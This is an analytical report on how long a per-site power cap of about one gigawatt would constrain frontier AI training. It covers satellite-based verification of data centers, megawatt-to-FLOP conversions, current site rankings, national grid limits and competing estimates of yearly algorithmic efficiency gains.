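# How long a fixed limit on data-center size or power would constrain frontier AI

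## What a power cap limits, and how large today's sites are

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their power supply and cooling. AI companies train their most capable systems, known as frontier models, in data centers that hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The largest of these sites can now draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average. One way to slow or contain AI development would be a facility cap, a fixed limit on the power or physical size of any single data center. A cap of one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would almost exactly match the power of the largest AI data center in operation.

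The AI capability that developers could reach under a fixed cap would rise over time. Researchers keep finding training methods that reach a given capability with less computation. Newer chips do more computation per watt, and owners can install them in existing data centers. Developers can also train for longer, or spread the work across several sites. How many years a cap would constrain frontier AI depends on how fast these changes happen and on what counts as a constraint.

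### Why write the limit in megawatts

Outsiders can check the size of a data center far more easily than they can check what its chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the launch post for a public database of large AI sites, describes the research group's method. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a big site needs big chillers and cooling towers, which show up in satellite images. Epoch's staff measure the cooling equipment, infer the power capacity from it, and compare the result with building permits and company statements. Outsiders also have time to watch a site being built. Among the sites in the database at launch, the period from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ran from 1 to 3.6 years.

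Governments could do the same to each other. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect violations of a possible treaty on AI. Some of them, including satellite images, infrared images and electricity-grid data, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. A determined violator could try to evade these methods by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake or the sea, or putting the data center inside a power plant, where its consumption is hard to pick out. It could also split the hardware among many small sites. Epoch finds sites under about 100 MW harder to spot, but a site that violated a 1 GW cap would be at least ten times that size.

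Computation is much harder to observe. From outside, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The standard unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A government could limit training compute directly, and many proposals do. But Wasil and colleagues treat oversized data centers and oversized training runs as separate violations, and they expect that inspectors could detect oversized training runs only if the chips logged their own activity.

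A facility cap is therefore only a loose substitute for a limit on training compute. It limits how fast one site can compute, but not how long the site runs, how many sites a company owns or how many of them work on the same model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's whole fleet at about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and a 1 GW cap on each site would have let the company keep all of it. The cap would also apply to sites that only serve customers, which a training limit would not cover.

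A power cap also has to specify whether it covers IT power or total facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity for a site's computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overhead. Total facility power includes that overhead, and at peak it is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. A 1 GW cap on total facility power would therefore leave only about 710 to 830 MW for computing. The calculations below use limits on IT power because it converts most directly into FLOP.

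### From megawatts to FLOP

The conversion takes a few steps, and each introduces an assumption. The example uses NVIDIA's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 that has become the industry's standard unit for measuring computing capacity.

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and it also needs network switches, storage, and processors to feed it data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for an earlier database of chip clusters, accounts for this equipment by multiplying the chip's rated power by 1.82, a figure from the specifications of NVIDIA's H100 server. That comes to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so one gigawatt of IT power runs about 770,000 H100s.

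An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on numbers stored in 16 bits, so all 770,000 together can reach 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Training runs always fall short of this peak because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that goes into useful work. A common assumption for large runs is 40%, which gives about 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the site completes about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

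In one line:

training compute = IT power × energy efficiency × utilization × time

Energy efficiency here is computation per unit of energy, in FLOP/s per watt. It is about 7.7 × 10¹¹ for the H100 and its share of the server. A facility cap fixes only the IT power, and the other three factors can still rise.

Utilization can increase the least, because it cannot exceed 100%. Run length can increase somewhat more. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are probably a poor use of money, but nine months is 2.7 times the 100 days in the example. Many developers also now do much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed and would alone raise the total to about 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

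Data centers with similar power already differ a good deal in energy efficiency. Researchers express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. In March 2026, the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had an estimated 910 MW of IT power and about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, which SpaceX's AI division runs in Tennessee, reached 946 MW a few months later, but with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, because its chips do more computation per watt. A full gigawatt of Colossus 2's hardware would complete about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the assumptions of the 16-bit example. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 150 MW in February 2026, a sixth of Colossus 2's power, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at just 7% of Colossus 2's. An inspector who knows a site's power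 but not its chips could easily misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two.

### How much room a gigawatt leaves

Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One gigawatt of H100s could do more than five times as much in 100 days, so about 190 MW would have been enough to train Grok 4 in that time.

Grok 4 is no longer at the frontier, and there is less evidence about newer models. Companies seldom disclose training compute, and Epoch AI marks its own figures for several closed models as speculative. LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, has some informal estimates. A contribution to *My picture of the present in AI* puts both Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and an OpenAI model known as Spud at about 10²⁷ FLOP, perhaps a bit more. It follows the same steps as above,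 with 200,000 H100s at a site of about 300 MW completing 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% utilization. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same number for a frontier model of 2026. These are guesses about what a company could plausibly have done with hardware that is known to exist, and nobody outside the companies has checked them against the actual training runs.

Both estimates count 8-bit operations, so they should be compared with the 8-bit version of the worked example, 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On that basis, a 1 GW site of H100s has about four times the capacity the run needed. For Grok 4, the factor was five. A 1 GW cap would have allowed all of these models, and even with chips from 2022, their developers would have had several times the power they needed.

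Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so that room, a factor of four or five, amounts to roughly a year of growth. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts training compute of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2028, more than a gigawatt of H100s could complete in 100 days at either precision.

### Where sites stand

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the most recent ranking, as of early November. New Carlisle is the only site above 1 GW of IT power, and it exceeds that level only slightly.

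| Site | Owner | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | under 1,531 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | under 824 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | under 824 MW | 1,750 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion | Meta | under 824 MW | 1,632 MW (2028) |

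Epoch AI expects about 80% of these outside estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives New Carlisle a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. That error is small for a method that relies so heavily on photographs of cooling equipment, but a regulator with nothing better could not tell whether New Carlisle complies with a 1 GW cap. Whether the cap covers IT power or total facility power matters about as much. If it covered total facility power, Colossus 2 would exceed it whether its IT power is multiplied by 1.2 or 1.4, and Abilene would exceed it at 1.4.

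The figures also measure capacity, and Epoch AI finds that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that. A gigawatt site is seldom devoted to a single model. Colossus 2, for example, serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner, so the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster.

Sites have reached this size quickly. In August 2024 the record was 237 MW, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska. From that site to Colossus 2 in June 2026, Epoch AI counts six records and fits a growth rate of 2.3 times a year, or a doubling every 10 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. Six records are few for fitting a trend, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and sizes within their likely errors, the fitted growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year.

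Growth may already be about to slow. The expansions due by early 2027 roughly follow the trend, but the three record sites due in 2028 would have only about half the power needed to stay on it. A line fitted to the completed and planned sites together, and allowed to bend, rises by a factor of only 1.5 a year after the bend, doubling every 20 months. Epoch calls this weak evidence, which seems right because companies may still enlarge their plans or announce new sites. But delays could make growth slower, since construction is more often late than early.

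Computing capacity has grown faster than power. By Epoch AI's estimate, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to the 1.1 million of Colossus 2. Better chips would roughly explain the difference between the two rates. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, computation per watt must grow by about 40% a year, which matches the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A cap on power would stop the 2.3-fold yearly growth in power but leave the 40% yearly gain in efficiency.

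Even without a cap, the computing capacity of the largest data center would barely grow over the next year or so. In June 2026, Epoch expected that no site would clearly surpass Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. It expected capacity to jump after that, to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and slightly more at Meta's Hyperion.

### The caps that governments are adopting now

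Some governments are already limiting the size of data centers or halting new ones. Israel is the clearest case. In mid-2026 its Electricity Authority stopped processing connection requests for 140 days. Globes' *Electricity Authority halts server farm permits* reported that the requests had reached 27,000 MW, about three times the country's average consumption. In October the authority planned to limit each new data center to 200 MW. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Управление электроэнергии ограничит мощность новых дата-центров 200 Мв* (2026), which relays a report in the business daily Calcalist, the regulator is concerned that a very large site suddenly disconnecting can disturb the grid's frequency and cause widespread outages. Limiting the size of each site would also leave room for more of them. Fifty applications exceed the limit, including one for 1,100 MW in Hadera.

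The journalist Idan Eretz (2026), in *רשות החשמל קבעה*, adds that the authority set a ceiling of 1,300 MW for the whole sector. The limits were still open to public comment a week later, when the full consultation document came out (Eretz, 2026, *ערבויות של מאות מיליונים*). None of these accounts gives AI capability as a reason for the limits.

Other European and Middle Eastern restrictions have the same cause. Denmark's grid operator paused large new connections after requests reached 60 GW, including 14 GW for data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denmark presses pause on new data center grid connections*. Ireland stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin in 2021 because of rising electricity demand. It has since replaced the halt with a rule that a new data center may connect if it has on-site generators or batteries that can meet its full demand, according to Energy Connects'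 *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*.

The Irish rule makes sense for managing a grid but would be useless as a limit on AI, because chips compute equally well on power from a nearby generator. Israel's per-site limit has a similar weakness. If the 200 MW includes cooling, a site has about 140 to 170 MW of IT power, and with hardware as efficient as that of Colossus 2 it could still complete a run the size of Grok 4's in under 100 days. The ceiling on the whole sector is more restrictive, since it limits the total computing the country can host, however developers divide it up. These measures show that a regulator can write a limit on site size into the ordinary grid-connection procedure. There is no evidence yet from them on how well such a limit works when developers want the most capable model they can get.

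### What it means for a cap to stop constraining

People who ask how long a cap would last can have quite different events in mind, and the answer for the same cap can depend on which event they mean.

A government might worry about a particular dangerous capability, such as the ability to run AI research without human help. Suppose that training a model with this capability would take 10 GW today. The gap ratio is the power needed today divided by the cap, so a 1 GW cap gives a ratio of 10. The cap stops constraining once chips and algorithms have together improved tenfold, because a single permitted site can then train the model. The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows how much computation a given dangerous capability requires, and a gap ratio of 3 leads to very different policy from a gap ratio of 100.

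Developers under a 1 GW cap could already reproduce today's best models. If the public estimates are right, the frontier runs of 2025 and early 2026 would have needed about 190 to 250 MW of H100s for 100 days, a gap ratio of roughly a quarter. When developers could reproduce these models is an open question only for much lower caps, perhaps 100 MW or less, or for countries whose chips are much less efficient.

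The most demanding test is whether capped developers keep pace with the uncapped frontier, the best capability that developers would reach if no cap existed. Better algorithms would not ensure this, because they, like better chips, raise effective compute for capped and uncapped developers alike. Effective compute, the usual yardstick, is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains in algorithmic efficiency. Uncapped developers would also have larger sites. If the power of the largest site kept growing 2.3-fold a year from 1 GW, it would be 12 times the capped power after three years. At the slower rate that Epoch infers from current construction plans, it would be about 3.4 times. Capped developers could make up the difference only by training for longer or by joining several sites together, and a cap on single sites prevents neither. By this test, the cap would start to bind when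 some developer would otherwise have put more than a gigawatt into one training run. That could happen soon, since New Carlisle is at 1,037 MW.

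## How much less compute the same capability needs each year

The algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. With a gain of 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training to reach today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after.

Published estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed for the same capability vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, a range from a single 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold. Over three years, a 2-fold yearly reduction cuts the compute needed by a factor of 8, and a 60-fold reduction by a factor of 216,000. Some of the disagreement is noise, and the rest arises because researchers use one name for several different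 quantities.

### The cheapest model at each level

One way to measure the yearly gain is to track the least training compute needed to reach a fixed score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks. A researcher lists the models that reach the score and marks each one that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list. The slope of a straight line fitted to the marked models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly gain. This method needs almost no theory, but it requires a reliable compute figure for every marked model and a score that means the same thing for old and new models.

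The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line at each of twelve score levels. The median of the twelve rates is 16-fold a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgment is 57-fold.

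One score level accounts for much of the difference. At 45 points the fitted rate is about 30,000-fold a year. The line there begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. Advances in training during that week did not cut the compute needed to a tenth. Without the 45-point level, the same weights give about 25-fold a year. Scher gave no weight to the three highest levels, which had very few models and rates of only 2-, 6- and 11-fold.

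A critic suspected that the whole result was driven by Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both of which used a lot of compute for what they achieved. When Scher removed them, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. The median is therefore more believable, but it has its own bias. The method selects the model with the lowest compute at each level, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is quite likely to end up on the line. Missing models can also change the slope. Scher had no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which may well have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute. If so, including it would make the line less steep.

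Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba directly, without fitting a trend line, gives a similar rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher on tests. That is a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it costs users more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

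After weighing other studies, Scher estimated that the compute needed for the same capability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic's forecast for one particular capability level was fairly close, and implies a drop of about 13-fold over the following year.

### Fitting compute, date and performance together

The other common method uses every model in a dataset, including the inefficient ones. Researchers write an equation that links performance to scale and date, then adjust its constants to fit the data. They credit any improvement that scale cannot explain to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way.

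The standard early estimate is Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected 231 language models going back to 2012 and fitted this equation:

L = E + A / (q_N × N)^α + B / (q_D × D)^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. E is the loss that would remain at any scale, and A, B, α and β are constants. The two q terms represent software quality, so doubling q_D has the same effect as doubling the data. Ho and Besiroglu's team assumed that both q terms grow exponentially with the calendar date.

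"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models," a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. When Ho later recalculated the interval with newer data, it widened to between 1.5- and 64-fold a year, while the central estimate stayed at about 3-fold.

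If the q terms depend only on the date, every lab has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this is plainly untrue and can bias the estimate in either direction, because labs choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit overestimates the benefit of scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. The reverse happens if labs with weaker methods use more data to compensate. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year, and the fitted rates were 16.5% and 93%, respectively.

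Some evidence suggests that the 2024 fit overstates the rate of progress. Controlled experiments put β, which measures how much extra data helps, at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is a fraction with β in the denominator, so a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Taken literally, this would make the halving time six years instead of eight months. Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument, and Ho and Besiroglu's team attributes the low β to the scale of the models in their dataset. A six-year halving time is also very hard to reconcile with the two Qwen models. Still, Ho has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

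A later paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gets around part of the problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. The value of k was estimated only within families of models that share one training recipe, so that compute was the main thing that varied. Three families, each with four models, had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Their average k was 0.168. Using that value to calculate b for every other model showed that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for the same capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each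 year.

This allows for differences in software between labs, but it assumes that compute helps every lab as much as it helped Meta, and a dozen models are little evidence for that. The estimate is 4-fold using the Llama 2 family alone and 20-fold using Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assume that k stays constant, which means that a better algorithm reduces compute by the same factor in small and large training runs.

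The same equation shows how fast models would improve if training compute stopped growing. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With compute fixed, better software alone would add about 0.3 units a year, so that step would take nearly two years instead of one. The estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and at the low end the step would take more than five years.

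### A contest with fixed rules

Whitfill suggests running experiments that deliberately vary the algorithms or the compute. An online contest called the NanoGPT speedrun comes fairly close to this. Contestants train a small language model, about the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, until it reaches a set loss on a set body of text. The fastest run on eight H100 chips holds the record, and contestants document every record in full.

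In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP behind each contest record and compared the estimates with the original GPT-2 baseline. The compute needed fell about 30-fold over seven years, or 1.6-fold a year. Contestants saved time almost entirely by doing fewer operations. Running the same operations faster contributed a factor of only 1.1.

The compute figures here are more reliable than those for most commercial models, whose developers disclose very little. But the contest tests a narrow kind of progress, because contestants, unlike frontier developers, cannot change the data, enlarge the model or use post-training. The runs are also hundreds of millions of times smaller than the one that produced Grok 4. Some of the tricks probably work only at this size, as the contest's founder has acknowledged. The 1.6-fold figure is therefore best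 read as the rate for small models when developers improve only the algorithm.

### Better data or better algorithms

Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, raises a puzzle about the higher estimates. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs, and the known changes in architecture cannot easily explain a gain anywhere near that large.

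Ho's explanation has two parts. First, some algorithmic changes save more compute in larger runs, so a few old inventions become more useful as developers scale up. Second, training data has improved. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web text. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add material written by paid experts or other AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Ho thinks data may account for most of the measured gain, though he is not sure the numbers support this.

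Attempts to retrain GPT-2 give a rough idea of how much better data helps. When Gundlach adds better data to the speedrun results, the total gain in compute efficiency rises from 30-fold to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Part of that increase comes from using data more sensibly, since OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over and with a poor balance between model size and data. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone contributed a factor of 2 to 4 over the period.

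*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a more skeptical account. It starts from nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, against $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post tentatively divides this 600-fold drop over seven years into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fuller use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined factor of 40, or 1.7-fold a year. The post estimates that all improvements in the core algorithm since 2018 total less than 10-fold, excluding the Transformer design itself and a correction to how developers set its size.

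One reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists improvements that this account leaves out, including Muon, a training procedure that by itself saves about half the compute. The reply also compares three families of models from 2021 and 2023 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible ending to a short passage. The compute they needed for the same score differed by a factor of ten or more. None of them learned from a larger model or from synthetic data, so the difference came from ordinary choices of training recipe and data. This supports Whitfill's point that labs working at about the same time can have very different software.

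Training data can resemble the test, which is a problem for HellaSwag and for benchmarks generally. FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text that recent GPT-2 replications use, may be better training material in general, or it may just be closer to HellaSwag's questions. Gundlach suspects that data explains more of the progress on specialized benchmarks than on general text prediction. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, and newer models have had more opportunity to benefit from this. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly for this reason, because the models also improve on tasks that nobody tuned them for.

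Better data and better algorithms both let a capped site train a better model, but improvements in data are harder to slow with a cap. A company can filter text or generate synthetic examples at any number of smaller sites, then send the data to the training site.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Two OpenAI models make it possible to check these estimates by hand. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model of the pair took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer, so a little over 210,000. With the same assumptions as before, a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilization, that comes to:

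210,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and is far better. It scores between 80% and 85% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, depending on how long its user lets it reason.

A better score from equal compute shows that the software improved, but calculating the factor requires knowing how much compute the older methods would have needed to get the same score. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho inferred this from how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute across OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, and estimated a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Over the five years and two months between the two models, that compounds to between about 36-fold and 4,000-fold. At that rate, the methods of 2020 would have needed between about 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP to match a model that OpenAI trained with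 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

That range is wide for a comparison between two well-documented models, and the errors go in both directions. The later GPT models on Ho's curve had better software than GPT-3, so the curve probably understates the compute that GPT-3's own methods would have required. But a count of training compute leaves out the extra computation that gpt-oss-20b, unlike GPT-3, does each time it answers. If OpenAI used a larger model to produce some of the training data, the count leaves that out too.

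MMLU is also an old test. Epoch AI found it hard to compare GPT-3 directly with recent models because the newer ones score near the maximum on the benchmarks where GPT-3 could score at all. OpenAI's o3 reached 93% on MMLU. With scores this high, MMLU cannot measure progress on the long, difficult tasks that now separate the best models from the rest.

### Why falling prices are a poor guide

There is much more evidence about the price of using AI than about the compute needed to train it, because prices are public. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of inference, or running a finished model, so the estimate does not measure how much less compute training needs each year.

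Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how much of such a price drop comes from better algorithms. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark from the amount of text it reads and writes and from prices between April 2024 and late 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for the money, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of companies cutting their profit margins, they looked only at models that anyone can download and host, where competition keeps prices close to costs. They then divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a drop of about 3-fold a year that they attributed to better algorithms. Before these corrections, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

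Even the corrected figure need not match the gain in training efficiency. A developer can train a small model on far more data than would be efficient, which takes more training compute but lowers the price of each answer. The opposite happened with the two Qwen models, where the newer one cost less to train but more to run. Both kinds of estimate often come out near 3-fold, but this is largely a coincidence.

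The most recent attempt to combine the evidence, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four estimates into an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Three of the estimates come from training, but the main one measures inference compute. That suits the paper's purpose of estimating how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, but it makes the result only indirect evidence about training. The underlying estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency gain is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could become self-accelerating.

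### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whose progress to measure. Scher measured catch-up, the decline in compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Developers who are catching up have advantages that those at the frontier lack. They know the goal is attainable, may know roughly how others got there, and can train on the more capable model's output. Progress at the frontier may therefore be much slower. It is also harder to measure, because nobody has trained the larger model, built with older methods, that would serve as the comparison.

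The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating when a second developer or country could reproduce an existing model. The frontier rate applies if a government sets the cap to keep everyone from a capability that no model yet has, because there is no stronger model to learn from. Using the 60-fold rate in that case would make a cap look almost useless, based on data on developers catching up to existing models.

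Counting post-training fully would raise the estimates instead. Epoch AI's 2024 figure leaves it out, and the later studies capture only part of it, because companies publish so little about the compute involved. Yet post-training has probably been the most productive area of recent years. By one estimate in Ho's review, the first reasoning models were worth about a 10-fold saving in compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. That was a single jump, so a yearly rate should not assume a similar one every year. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the capability of the best models has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change came at about the time reasoning models appeared. Some of this faster growth must come from the extra compute that developers put into post-training, and nobody outside the companies can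 say how much. Still, an estimate that relies mainly on pretraining before 2024 is probably too low for today.

Ho's best guess, which accounts for post-training, is that the compute needed for the same capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He holds this estimate loosely. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, reached a lower estimate of 6.3-fold a year after a similar comparison of sources.

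| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining, 231 models | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | 2–200 around an overall guess of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Inference, from prices | about 3 | 1.7–31 by score level, before corrections |
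| Gundlach, 2026 | Small models, fixed data and size | 1.6 (2.2 with better data) | not given |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, Ho's best guess | 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mainly inference, pooled | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

Later sections assume that the same capability needs 3 to 10 times less compute each year, with 5 times as the middle case. The lower end is close to the pretraining estimate and makes almost no allowance for post-training. The upper end is Ho's best guess, and the middle case is a little below the Rosetta Stone result. A 2-fold gain is the slow case to test against, because it is the bottom of Ho's interval and close to what the GPT-2 replications show for small models. Rates of 20-fold or more apply only to catching up with a model that somebody else has already trained.

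Better software alone would close a tenfold gap between a cap and a target in 40 months in the slow case, 25 months at 3-fold a year, 17 months at 5-fold and 12 months at 10-fold. All of these rates come from years when developers were also increasing training compute about fivefold a year, which they could not keep doing at a single site under a lasting cap.

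## Whether algorithms keep improving when compute is limited

Rapid growth in compute may have caused some of the algorithmic progress measured over the same period. Some changes to training methods, known as scale-dependent improvements, reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger runs, so the measured savings grow as developers scale up, even without new methods. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which is largely how they find better methods. A facility cap would limit the size of the largest runs but not most experiments, so its effect on algorithmic progress depends on whether larger runs or more experiments have contributed more.

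### Savings that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much past progress came from scale-dependent improvements. They took a small modern language model and reverted its features to older versions. Most of the modern features reduced the compute needed by less than 1.5-fold each, and together they reduced it by less than 10-fold. Ho and Besiroglu's team had estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

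The next experiments compared whole designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlies nearly all of today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. For each design, the team fitted this equation:

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, E its floor, C training compute and A a constant, while α measures how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The estimated α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

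The other large change whose benefit depends on scale came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers corrected the standard rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. The two rules give similar results at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP the corrected one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate all the gains to that larger scale, which they take as a 2023 compute budget, and get a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain.

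This estimate extrapolates the fitted lines by a factor of about 100,000, since the largest models in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. It also depends on a small gap between two exponents. If the gap is up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when the lines must still match the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they need not. Tuning may also explain part of the gap, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have done very little work on scaling LSTMs.

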